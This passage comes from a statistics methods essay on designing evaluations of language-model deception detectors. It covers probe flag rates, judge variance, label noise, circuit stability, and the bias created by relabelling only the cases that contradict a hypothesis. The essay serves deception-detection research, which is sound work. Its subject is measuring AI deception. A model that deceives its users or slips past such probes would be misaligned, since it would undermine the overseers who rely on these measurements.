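Wang found this pattern when comparing pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically need to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Either pairing the answers or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the gain for deception scenarios could be different.

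### Judges and wordings

A study with one judge and one set of instructions has a further source of error that doesn't shrink as the number of prompts grows. If J is the variance between the average ratings of the judges that the researcher might reasonably have used, a study with k judges has variance

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm} + \frac{J}{k}$$

Suppose reported deception rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across judges, so J = 0.0025. With one judge, 2,000 prompts and ten replies to each, the standard error is 0.05. A calculation from the prompts alone would give 0.005, which is ten times too small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) showed by simulation that the usual confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around an estimate that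 is still inaccurate.

Messing then measured the sources of variance in a safety benchmark, with three judges rating 141 responses. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular responses another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions on its own and repeated calls with the same settings each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49%. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions reduced it by another 5%, at more than ten times the cost.

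The share of score variance due to the judge varies a lot between tasks. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports 0.6% for machine translation and 43.8% for summarisation. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports over 94% for a benchmark score. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same material, and real differences between the items explained only 34.4% of the variation in a score.

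These figures mostly describe average scores. In a steering experiment, a judge that is too strict is equally strict with the steered and unsteered responses, so its strictness largely cancels out when their scores are compared. The comparison is still biased if the judge treats the two kinds of response differently, for instance because steering makes the text clumsier. Researchers can check for this in a small study by having a second judge model rate every response and comparing the two estimates of the effect.

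Researchers can vary a prompt's wording without collecting more replies. A researcher who plans ten replies per prompt can instead write ten paraphrases with the same meaning and sample each once, so that the average no longer depends on one phrasing. In Yagubyan's experiment, a second template with the same meaning changed a judge's majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

### Correlations between imprecise measurements

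Some studies don't compare two groups but ask whether two measurements rise and fall together, such as a prompt's average probe score and the model's deception rate on it. Noise in either one weakens the correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between examples. If the true correlation between two measurements is 0.50 and their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is 0.50 × √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.35. This raises the number of examples needed to detect the correlation with 80% power from about 29 to about 63.

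The average of m replies has a reliability of B/(B + W/m). With the earlier values of B and W, this is 0.2 for one reply and 0.71 for ten. If the probe scores are perfectly reliable, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.22 with one reply per prompt and 0.42 with ten. A researcher who samples each prompt once could easily conclude that the probe has little to do with the behaviour.

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Shared errors can make the observed correlation higher than the true one. Dividing an observed correlation by √(R_x R_y) doesn't recover the lost precision. An observed correlation of 0.35 in 40 examples has a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.59, which becomes 0.06 to 0.86 after the division.

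Measurement noise has a milder effect on a difference between two group means. It widens the spread within each group but, unlike wrong labels, does not change the expected difference. With a reliability of 0.6, the wider spread shrinks a standardised difference of 0.8 to 0.62, so the study needs 41 examples per group instead of 25.

### How much circuits change

In the circuit discovery study by Méloux and colleagues, introduced in the first section, each result depends on thousands of measurements at once. They studied three small language models on three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each task, the method scores every connection in the model by its effect on the output, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the most important connections as the circuit.

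The standard deviation of a connection's exactly computed effect across prompts was often about half its mean. An exact effect has no sampling noise, so this is all variation between prompts (B). Researchers use EAP, a fast approximation, because the exact calculation takes so much computation. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

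| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 |
| A newly generated dataset for the same task | 0.79 |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.80 |

The first row is surprisingly low, given that resampling is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size. The paraphrasing average leaves out the agreement task, so the rows aren't fully comparable.

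Changes of method could matter even more. In one model, switching between variants of the approximation, or between ways of averaging the scores, produced some circuits whose overlap with the median circuit was less than 0.1. The circuit also depended on how much random noise the team added to disrupt the input.

Part of this instability comes from the last step, which keeps or drops each connection outright. With 20 prompts and a standard deviation of half the mean, the standard error of an average effect is only 11% of the effect, but errors that small can still move connections near the cut-off in or out. The index is also sensitive to small changes when circuits are small. One circuit had three connections and shared two of them with a median circuit of six, which gives 2/7, or 0.29. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for one task by varying many settings, and only 464 of the model's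 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. The most common connection was in 92% of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common was in 49%. They acknowledge that circuits may share a stable core of connections while the rest change, which their index would not show because it counts all connections equally.

They recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap and how much the circuit's accuracy varies. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their own resampling results reached it. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test alternatives, and vary the strength of the intervention. For a study with a few dozen prompts, I would also report how often each connection appears across the resamples, since that shows which parts of the circuit are worth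 discussing.

### The case for few subjects and many measurements

Some psychologists have long argued that a handful of subjects is enough if the researcher measures each one thoroughly. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point to vision research, where papers often report data from two or three people who each complete a very large number of trials. The field shows no sign of the replication failures that have troubled social psychology. They attribute this to precise measurement on physical scales such as contrast, theories that predict exact curves, and practised observers who vary little. Each person in such a study is a separate replication of the experiment.

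They illustrated the argument with four simulated people, each with 400 reaction times in each of four conditions. Some had the effect in question and others didn't. Testing each person separately detected the effect more than 90% of the time in those who had it. A standard test on the group average was just as powerful when all four had the effect, but its power fell to about 30% when any of them lacked it. The simulation assumes that people differ in this all-or-nothing way, which favours testing them separately.

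The usual objection to studying only four people is that they can't represent a population. If all four show an effect, the exact 95% interval for the share of people who have it is 40% to 100%. Smith and Little accept that studies need more participants when they estimate population values or when measuring people changes them. *Remarkably reproducible psychological (memory) phenomena in the classroom* replies that large samples often consist of whichever students were available, so they don't represent a well-defined population either. That is a fair criticism of many large studies, but it doesn't make a sample of four more representative.

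For measuring average effects, the evidence mostly favours testing more people over running more trials per person. Jeff Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, drew simulated experiments from eight large sets of reaction times, keeping the total number of trials fixed. For most of the 19 effects, many people with few trials each gave more power than few people with many trials each. The two-level formula predicts this, because only B/n can change when nm is fixed. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, found that the number of trials matters most when W is large compared with B, meaning that people vary more from trial to trial than from one another.

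### When the subject is one model

The small-sample approach is in some ways better suited to claims about one model than to claims about one person. People remember earlier trials and get tired, whereas a researcher can start a model afresh for every prompt. Another laboratory can also test exactly the same model if the weights are available.

Repeating a deception scenario can't replace testing new ones, because each scenario is one example from a large and poorly defined set of situations. In a vision experiment, however, the researcher can show the same flash of light a thousand times, because the question is about flashes of that brightness. Unlike visual contrast, probe scores also have no natural scale, and no theory predicts how they should change from one scenario to another.

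For claims about language models in general, a study of one model has a sample size of one, however many prompts it uses. Repeating the study on five models helps, and a result that appears in each model is more convincing than one that appears only in the average. But models from different developers learn from similar data by similar methods, so five models are probably less independent than five people. In the circuit study, the average overlap under resampling on the agreement task was 1.00 for the oldest and smallest model and below 0.7 for the two larger ones. A researcher who had tested only the smallest model would have concluded that the method was perfectly stable.

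## Choosing between more examples and better labels

A researcher with the 40 transcripts and another week could label new transcripts or have someone reread the old ones. If the aim is to find out which of two probes is more accurate, a proof supports labelling new transcripts.

### The case for one label per item

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, considered a researcher who can collect a fixed number of labels and wants to pick the better of two classifiers. The researcher can label each item once, or label a third as many items three times each and take the majority vote. The researcher then picks the classifier that agrees with more of the final labels. Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier when the total number of labels is large enough.

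Suppose one probe is right on 80% of transcripts and another on 70%, their mistakes are unrelated, and each label is right 80% of the time. A researcher who can collect 120 labels has about an 86% chance of picking the better probe by labelling 120 transcripts once each, and about a 79% chance by labelling 40 transcripts three times each.

The proof gives each item a score of +1 if only the better classifier agrees with its label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise. The researcher picks correctly if the total is positive. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of +1, −1 and 0. By Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly unlikely totals become rarer, the chance of a wrong pick among n items shrinks at the same exponential rate as

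$$\left(2\sqrt{xy}+z\right)^n$$

With single labels, the example has x = 0.22, y = 0.16 and z = 0.62, so each item multiplies the chance of a wrong pick by about 0.995. Taking the majority of three labels per item raises label accuracy to 89.6% and lowers the multiplier to 0.992. That is better per item, but three single-label items use the same number of labels and together give a multiplier of 0.986. If labels were random coin tosses, both designs would be useless. Dorner and Hardt showed that the advantage of extra items grows as the labels become more accurate, whatever the number of votes.

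A rougher calculation also supports labeling more items rather than collecting more votes per item. Tripling the number of items shrinks the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Collecting three votes per item instead of one multiplies the expected lead of the better classifier by 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the accuracy of a single label. This factor is never more than 1.5.

The theorem assumes that items and labels are independent, that every label is more likely right than wrong, and that unlabelled items cost almost nothing. It covers only large budgets. Dorner and Hardt have a conjecture for small budgets, which held in more than four billion combinations of settings they checked by computer.

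The labels also must not favour the worse classifier, either directly or because voting improves them more on some items than on others. Suppose the better probe alone is right on 12% of transcripts, and the worse probe alone is right on 8%. The labels are right 60% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second, perhaps because the worse probe learned from the same labeller's mistakes. The better probe's expected measured lead is then 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 8 = −4 points, and adding transcripts only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong probe. Voting can correct this, but here it takes more than 20 votes per transcript.

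Bogdan also favours collecting more data. He treats p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 as weak evidence and tells researchers to aim for p < 0.001. If the true flag rates are 70% and 35%, a study needs about 61 transcripts per group to reach that threshold with 80% power, which is 82 more in total than the running study has. If two people each spent ten minutes on every new transcript, labelling would take about 27 hours of their combined time, plus the time to produce the transcripts.

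### When each transcript has a price

If labels are wrong at random at rate e in both of two equal groups, the attenuation factor is 1 − 2e. For small effects, n transcripts then give about as much statistical power as n(1 − 2e)² correctly labelled ones. We can call this second number the useful sample size.

Take e = 0.2. A single-label transcript counts as 0.6² = 0.36 of a correctly labelled one. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of the labels are wrong:

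$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3 = 3\times0.04\times0.8+0.008 = 0.104$$

A transcript with three labels therefore counts as (1 − 0.208)² = 0.627. Let c be the cost of obtaining one transcript, measured in labels. A budget of C pays for C/(c + 1) transcripts with one label or C/(c + 3) with three, so the useful sample sizes are

$$\frac{0.36\,C}{c+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.627\,C}{c+3}$$

If transcripts are free, one label per transcript is better than three, at 0.36 per label compared with 0.21. If a transcript costs c times as much as a label, the two designs are equal when 0.36(c + 3) = 0.627(c + 1), so three labels are better when c is above about 1.7.

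The break-even cost depends strongly on the error rate, e. It also drops if the researcher requests a third label only when the first two disagree. This gives the same final labels as always collecting three, but uses an average of 2 + 2e(1 − e) labels per transcript, or 2.32 at e = 0.2. Dorner and Hardt mention this strategy as a possible way to make repeated labels more competitive, but don't analyse it.

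| Error rate of one label | Error rate of a majority of three | Break-even cost, always three labels | Break-even cost, third label only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Suppose labelling a transcript takes ten minutes, but writing and checking the scenario behind it takes an hour, so c = 6. With 40 hours and a 20% error rate, the researcher can make 34 transcripts with one label each, for a useful sample size of 12, or 26 transcripts with three labels each, for a useful sample size of 16. If the transcripts already exist in a log, 40 hours is enough time for 240 labels. Labelling 240 transcripts once each gives a useful sample size of 86, compared with 50 for labelling 80 transcripts three times each.

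The same method applies to one slow, careful reader. A transcript is worth 0.81 if its label has a 5% error rate, 2.25 times as much as with a 20% error rate. If transcripts are free, the careful label is worth buying at up to 2.25 times the price of the quick one. When c = 6, that limit rises to almost ten times the price.

The figures for voting assume independent mistakes, so the break-even costs are higher for judge models and for readers who share a flawed rule.

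### Rare positives

Deceptive transcripts may be so rare that the researcher can't obtain more, in which case rereading the ones in hand is the only way to increase the useful sample size. But improving label accuracy can be the better choice even when unlabelled transcripts are free. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, a labeller who gets 95% of each category right marked 68 as deceptive, 49 of them wrongly. The researcher has the budget for 136 more labels.

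- New transcripts: 136 more, with one label each, enlarge the "deceptive" group from 68 to about 77, of which 72% are still honest.
- Rereading: two more readings of each of the 68, with the majority deciding, leave a group of about 24, of which 19 are deceptive.

Rereading raises the attenuation factor from 0.28 to 0.80. Because honest transcripts are so plentiful, the useful sample size is roughly the size of the "deceptive" group times the square of this factor. Adding new transcripts raises the useful sample size from about 5 to 6, while rereading raises it to 15. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares designs that give every item the same number of labels.

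### Systematic errors

More transcripts reduce only part of the error in an estimate. If b is the bias from systematic label errors and s²/n is the variance from sampling, the average squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

The table assumes a standard error of 15 points with 40 transcripts, as in the running study. Typical error is the square root of the formula above. The last column gives the chance of a significant result if the true gap is zero.

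| Transcripts | Standard error | Typical error, bias of 5 points | Typical error, bias of 10 points | False positives, bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 10% |
| 400 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 56% |
| 4,000 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 10.1 | almost 100% |

At 40 transcripts, sampling error is still the bigger problem. Doubling the sample would reduce a typical error of 18.0 points to 14.6, while halving the bias would reduce it only to 15.8. At 400 transcripts, doubling the sample would reduce the error only from 11.1 to 10.5, while halving the bias would reduce it to 6.9. But false positives become more common with every added transcript, so a researcher who suspects a shared cue, such as a word that both the judge and the probe respond to, should deal with it before adding more.

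Voting doesn't help with a bias that all the labellers share. A different procedure can help, such as using a reader who sees the facts of the scenario as well as the model's reply, or a judge that sees the reply with the suspicious phrase removed.

### Absolute accuracy and strict alarm limits

Dorner and Hardt make an exception for researchers who want to know exactly how accurate a classifier is, rather than which of two is better. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a probe that is right on 90% of transcripts will match only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels, however many there are. If each label is instead the majority vote of three, the probe will match 82%. Two probes can still be compared using single labels because the same errors pull both figures towards 50%.

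Label quality matters most when measuring a very low false-positive rate. In the earlier example, 1% of the transcripts labelled "honest" were really deceptive, which made a true false-positive rate of 0.1% look like 1%. Among 3,000 transcripts labelled "honest", the probe flags about 30, and 27 of those really are deceptive. Labelling another 30,000 transcripts the same way would leave the apparent rate at 1%, but rereading the 30 flagged transcripts and correcting their labels would bring it down to 0.1%.

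Using the probe to choose which labels to recheck is acceptable here, as an exception to the rule, because every false alarm in the set is among the flagged transcripts, and the deceptive transcripts that the probe missed barely change the total of 3,000. The person rechecking the labels should still see the 30 flagged transcripts mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which are which.

### Disputed definitions and differing opinions

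In Dorner and Hardt's model, the correct label is the one a majority of the whole population of labellers would choose. If researchers disagree about whether a lie told in role-play is deception, that majority does not resolve the question, and the labels on a thousand more role-play transcripts will be just as doubtful. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels per item for a small first sample and using the disagreements to fix the instructions and the choice of labellers before switching to one label per item.

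Sometimes the researcher wants to measure the spread of opinion itself, such as how many people would feel deceived by a reply. One label per item then gives the wrong answer. Suppose 60% of people would call a reply deceptive. Model A correctly predicts 60%, and model B predicts 90%. With one rating per reply, the observed share is always 0% or 100%. Model A's average distance from it is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48 points, and model B's is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42, so the worse model looks better. Adding more such replies with one rating each would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. With ten ratings per reply, the average distance is about 12 points for model A and 30 for model B.

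Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted distributions to real ratings of offensive and toxic comments, then simulated human raters, a model that answers exactly as the raters do, and a slightly distorted model. When they measured the distance between a model's average answer and the raters' average, collecting up to 100 responses per item could be a better use of the budget than adding items. With 1,000 items, the difference between the two models was significant only with at least 25 raters per item.

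When the measure was instead the number of items on which each model came closer to the raters, adding items helped more than improving the labels. A small change in a model's distance from the raters on one item alters the average but seldom changes which model is closer.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categorical ratings and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. For each of five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, nearly always with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority vote, while more raters per item are better for capturing the range of opinion. Their advice on the majority vote agrees with Dorner and Hardt.

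These simulations have limits that matter for a probing study. Increasing the number of responses per item adds answers from each model as well as raters, so part of the benefit comes from sampling the models more often. Homan and colleagues treated ratings as independent between items, although one harsh rater can affect many items. They also chose the shapes of their distributions by eye. The figures of 25 or 100 raters per item therefore don't apply to deception transcripts, especially if the label is a matter of fact.

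### Labels for training

The advice for testing doesn't automatically apply to training. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured the trade-off on models that are now old. They assumed that a label from a small language model cost $0.10 and a correct label cost $1. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, varying how they split the budget between the two. The table gives the best split they found, averaged over three sets of commonsense questions.

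| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the cheap labels made up nine tenths of the total but took about half the money. Mallen and Belrose's explanation is that even unreliable labels improve the model at first, but after enough of them it stops improving, and the remaining money is better spent on correct labels. If there is enough money to train almost fully on correct labels, the cheap ones are no longer worth buying.

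The dollar thresholds depend on the model. Llama-3 70B needed fewer good examples than the smaller 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on exam questions with only ten good examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels helped it. Stronger models may therefore favour a few good labels, though they point out that other features of OpenAI's service could explain this result. They also trained whole models on tasks that resemble ordinary text, so the thresholds for a linear deception probe may be quite different.

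Khan and Misri calculated an exchange rate between wrong and correct training labels. They fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of clean rows, then used it to find how many clean rows would give the same accuracy as a noisy set.

| Rows used | Wrong labels | Equivalent clean rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,413 | 20%, random | 481 |
| 2,818 | 20%, random | 1,098 |
| 2,818 | 20%, the most easily confused option | 455 |

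For the full set, one clean row was worth about 2.6 rows with random errors and about 6 with confusable ones. If a clean label costs twice as much as a noisy one, it is the better buy in both cases. The rows with random errors were worth 34% and 39% as many clean rows, close to the 36% that (1 − 2e)² gives, but this may be a coincidence because many of the questions had more than two options. Khan and Misri consider only the order of magnitude reliable, because each figure depends on a single run and a fitted curve, and the ratio for human labels could be different.

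Theory doesn't give one answer for training either. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found that one label per example is best on a fixed budget when the workers are good enough. If several labels per example already exist, *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) showed that training on all of them is more efficient than training on the majority label, provided the method correctly models how labellers make mistakes. If that model is wrong, the majority label is safer. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) identifies settings in which a method reaches the best possible predictions only if it combines the labels first. A few dozen transcripts are too few to check a detailed model of the labellers, so the majority label is usually the sensible choice.

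### A decision table

| Situation | Best use of the next few days |
|---|---|
| Comparing two probes, with random label errors and plenty of transcripts | Give one label to as many new transcripts as possible |
| Each new transcript costs several times as much as a label | Use two readers per transcript, and a third if they disagree |
| Positives are rare | Reread every transcript labelled positive |
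| The labeller and the probe may react to the same cue | Change the labelling procedure before adding transcripts |
| The claim is about a very low false-positive rate | Reread the "honest" transcripts that the probe flags |
| Readers disagree about the definition | Have several readers label a small sample, then rewrite the definition |
| The aim is to measure how opinions vary | Collect at least ten ratings per transcript |

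## Judging a result whose significance changes when labels change

If the researcher rereads the 40 transcripts and decides that one label was wrong, correcting it can move the p-value across 0.05, even though the estimated difference barely changes.

### One label in the running example

In the original table, the probe flags 14 of 20 "deceptive" transcripts and 7 of 20 "honest" ones, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.056. If one flagged transcript moves from "honest" to "deceptive", the counts become 15 of 21 and 6 of 19. There are still 21 flags among 40 transcripts. If flags were unrelated to labels, the chance that exactly 15 of them would fall in the group of 21 is

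$$\frac{\binom{21}{15}\binom{19}{6}}{\binom{40}{21}} = 0.0112$$

Fisher's test adds up the chances of all splits that are no more likely than this one. Splits with 15 or more flags in the "deceptive" group contribute 0.0132, and splits with 7 or fewer contribute 0.0121, so p = 0.025.

The table shows every way of changing a single label. The intervals use the normal approximation from the first section, which makes them slightly too narrow at this sample size.

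| Change | "Deceptive" flagged | "Honest" flagged | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p, Fisher | p, two-proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14/20 | 7/20 | 35 | 6 to 64 | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| Flagged, "honest" to "deceptive" | 15/21 | 6/19 | 40 | 11 to 68 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| Unflagged, "deceptive" to "honest" | 14/19 | 7/21 | 40 | 12 to 69 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Flagged, "deceptive" to "honest" | 13/19 | 8/21 | 30 | 1 to 60 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
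| Unflagged, "honest" to "deceptive" | 14/21 | 7/19 | 30 | 0 to 59 | 0.11 | 0.059 |

Each change moves the estimate by about 5 points, a third of its standard error. The intervals overlap almost completely.

The original labels already gave a difference of 35 points, and the p-value of 0.056 from Fisher's test isn't evidence that the probe didn't work. A researcher who uses that test would therefore be wrong to say that the effect appeared after the first correction. Under the two-proportion test, the result starts out significant and loses significance after either of the last two corrections. This doesn't show that the effect vanished, because the estimate is still 30 points and the data are compatible with a difference of nearly 60.

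Fisher's p-value also jumps for reasons unrelated to the size of the effect. The estimates in the last two rows are only half a point apart, but their p-values are 0.067 and 0.11. With so few transcripts there are few possible splits, and a small change in the group sizes can add another split to the sum that gives the p-value.

If the researcher is right about the transcript, the corrected table is still the better one to report, but it doesn't support a different conclusion from the original.

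### Significant in one analysis but not in another

In 2006, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. This claim is stronger than the familiar one that 0.05 is an arbitrary threshold, because even a large difference between two p-values can correspond to a small, uncertain difference between the effects.

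In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman takes two identical experiments, one with p = 0.2 and the other with p = 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first and consider the second strong evidence. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.53 standard errors. Both are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, and

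$$\frac{2.81-1.28}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.1$$

A difference of 1.1 standard errors is quite normal between two runs of the same experiment.

A claim that a probe works better on one model than on another needs a test of the difference between the two results, called an interaction test. Suppose a probe flags 14 of 20 deceptive and 7 of 20 honest transcripts from model A, and 12 of 20 and 9 of 20 from model B. The two-proportion test gives p = 0.027 for model A and p = 0.34 for model B. The differences in flag rate are 35 and 15 points, so the probe does 20 points better on A, but the 95% interval for that advantage is −22 to 62, which doesn't establish that the models differ. In an earlier post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Gelman mentions a political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper in which researchers instead compared whether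 each result was significant.

The √2 in Gelman's example assumes independent experiments, so it doesn't apply to the two versions of the running study, which use the same 40 transcripts and differ only in the label of one. Someone has to read that transcript to decide whether it is deceptive, because a significance test can't determine that.

### Counting the labels that would reverse the result

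Medical researchers measure how close a clinical trial's result is to the significance threshold with the fragility index, the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change to reverse statistical significance. *Fragility measures for typical cases* (Alexander, Baer and colleagues, 2026) traces the index to work by Feinstein and Walter on the effect of changing a few outcomes. Walsh and colleagues turned that idea into a count of patients. The original index applied only to significant results. A later version also counts the changes needed to make a non-significant result significant, and Alexander and colleagues give that count a minus sign.

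The original fragility index counts changes in outcomes while a trial's treatment groups stay fixed. In a probing study, the probe's flags are fixed but the labels that define the groups are in doubt, so a label version of the index counts transcripts that move between groups. Heston's "global" fragility index for trials also allows moves between groups. In a steering study where a judge labels the responses, the labels are the outcomes, so the original definition works unchanged.

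The running study has a label index of −1 under Fisher's test. Suppose another study flags 16 of 20 "deceptive" transcripts and 5 of 20 "honest" ones, which gives p = 0.001. Relabeling two flagged "deceptive" transcripts as "honest" and two unflagged "honest" ones as "deceptive" gives the same counts as the running study, with p = 0.056. The second study's index is 4 because these four changes remove significance and no three changes do.

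The index can then be compared with the number of labels in doubt. *The Fragility Index in a Cohort of Pediatric Randomized Controlled Trials* compares it with the number of patients left out of each trial's analysis, which was larger than the index in nearly half of the trials. For a probing study, the natural comparison is with the number of transcripts on which two readers disagreed. An index of 4 is reassuring if the readers disagreed on one transcript, but much less so if they disagreed on six.

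There are good objections to the index. In *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*, Schröder, Muensterer and Oetzmann von Sochaczewski (2022) calculated it for trials in 87 publications, found a correlation of −0.71 with the p-value, and concluded that the index is little more than a transformed p-value. It also loses information, since trials with p-values from 0.003 to 0.039 all had an index of 1. Researchers have no agreed cut-off for calling a result fragile, and low values are normal, with a typical median of 3 in *Recurring low statistical robustness in orthopaedic surgery*.

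The index also tends to be low for small studies. Schröder and colleagues repeat an example with two hypothetical trials that both have p = 0.02. In the first, 1 of 100 treated patients has a bad outcome, compared with 9 of 100 controls. In the second, 200 of 4,000 treated patients do, compared with 250 of 4,000 controls. The treatment reduces the risk by 89% in the first trial and 20% in the second, but the second has the higher index. A study of 40 transcripts will nearly always look fragile by this measure, even if its probe works well.

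The choice of test can also affect the index. According to *The fragility index*, a review of trials in head and neck cancer, some trials with an index of 0 by Fisher's test may have been significant by the less conservative chi-square test. The running study's index is −1 by Fisher's test but +1 by the two-proportion test.

Alexander and colleagues criticize the index for a different reason, its dependence on the most convenient cases. In data on 1,629 smokers, those who had quit were more likely to die during the study (p = 0.01, before adjusting for how long they had smoked). The index was 6, but all six changes had to come from people who had quit and died, a group that made up about 6% of the sample. Their alternative is the number of people who would have to be chosen at random to usually include enough who could reverse the result, which was 21 in this case.

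In the running study, 13 of the 40 transcripts could each make the result significant if relabeled: the 7 flagged "honest" ones and the 6 unflagged "deceptive" ones. Two transcripts chosen at random include at least one of these 55% of the time, so the alternative index is −2. The result was so close to the threshold that it doesn't depend on a few odd cases.

For trials, Alexander and colleagues also use a version of the index that allows only sufficiently likely changes. A version for labels could allow changes only to transcripts that a blind reader marked as unclear or labelled differently. The index would then be more informative than a p-value, which doesn't take into account which labels are doubtful. But neither can detect systematic error, and in a large study with such errors the index could be in the hundreds even if the probe is useless.

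### Rechecking only the inconvenient cases

The 13 transcripts that could make the running study significant are also the ones that contradict the hypothesis that the probe detects deception. A researcher who believes in the probe will naturally wonder whether their labels are wrong, for example when the probe flags a transcript labelled "honest". If the researcher rereads only these 13, every correction will enlarge the difference.

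This can create an effect even when every correction is right. Suppose a useless probe flags half of all transcripts in a study with 20 deceptive and 20 honest ones, and the labeller mislabelled 4 of each at random. The probe flags 10 of the 20 transcripts labelled "deceptive" and 10 of the 20 labelled "honest".

The researcher rereads the 10 flagged "honest" transcripts and the 10 unflagged "deceptive" ones. On average, two in each set are mislabelled, and the researcher finds and corrects all four.

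| Labels | Still wrong | "Deceptive" flagged | "Honest" flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 10/20 | 10/20 | 0 points |
| After rereading the contradicting cases | 4 | 12/20 | 8/20 | 20 points |
| After rereading all cases | 0 | 10/20 | 10/20 | 0 points |

The second set of labels is twice as accurate as the first but gives a worse answer. All the remaining errors are in transcripts where the wrong label agrees with the probe. The selective rereading has turned random errors into systematic ones.

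At this sample size, a 20-point difference gives p = 0.34. With 400 transcripts and the same procedure, the counts would be 120 of 200 and 80 of 200, and p would be below 0.001. For a useless probe that flags half of all transcripts, the false difference equals the label error rate, so even a 5% error rate would produce a false difference of 5 points.

The remedy is to reread every transcript, or a random share of each labelled group, without seeing the probe's scores. In the example, a researcher who rereads a random half finds about one error of each kind, and the expected difference stays at zero. If a contradicting case reveals a mistake, such as a gap in the definition, that is a reason to recheck all the labels. If selective corrections have already been made, having someone who hasn't seen the scores check the remaining transcripts is better than undoing the corrections.

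### Significance in a noisy study

Significant estimates from noisy studies are mostly overestimates, because the more noise there is, the larger an estimate has to be to reach significance. In a 2017 interview with Retraction Watch, *Why traditional statistics are often “counterproductive to research the human sciences”*, Andrew Gelman describes noise as random error that obscures a signal, whether it comes from a small sample, unmeasured factors or poor instruments. Eric Loken and Gelman argued in *Science* the same year that reaching significance despite a tiny sample and wrong labels does not mean an effect must be large, even though label errors usually shrink a difference.

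Suppose the true difference in flag rates is 10 points and the standard error is 15, as in the running study. To be significant, an estimate must be at least

$$1.96 \times 15 = 29.4 \text{ points}$$

from zero, nearly three times the true value. Only about 10% of such studies get there. Their estimates average 36 points in size, and about one in 24 has the wrong sign. With 360 transcripts, the standard error would be 5 points. About half of studies would then be significant, and their average estimate would be 14 points, which is much closer to the truth.

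Correcting for label errors makes the exaggeration worse if the researcher does it only after finding significance. With 10% of the labels in each group wrong, the expected difference shrinks from 10 points to 8. An estimate must still be at least 29 points to be significant, and dividing it by the attenuation factor of 0.8 raises it to at least 37. Dividing by 0.8 gives the right answer on average across all studies, but not across those selected for significance. Gelman (2017) recommends analysing all results instead of selecting on significance. Here that means reporting the difference under both the old and the new labels, regardless of which is significant.

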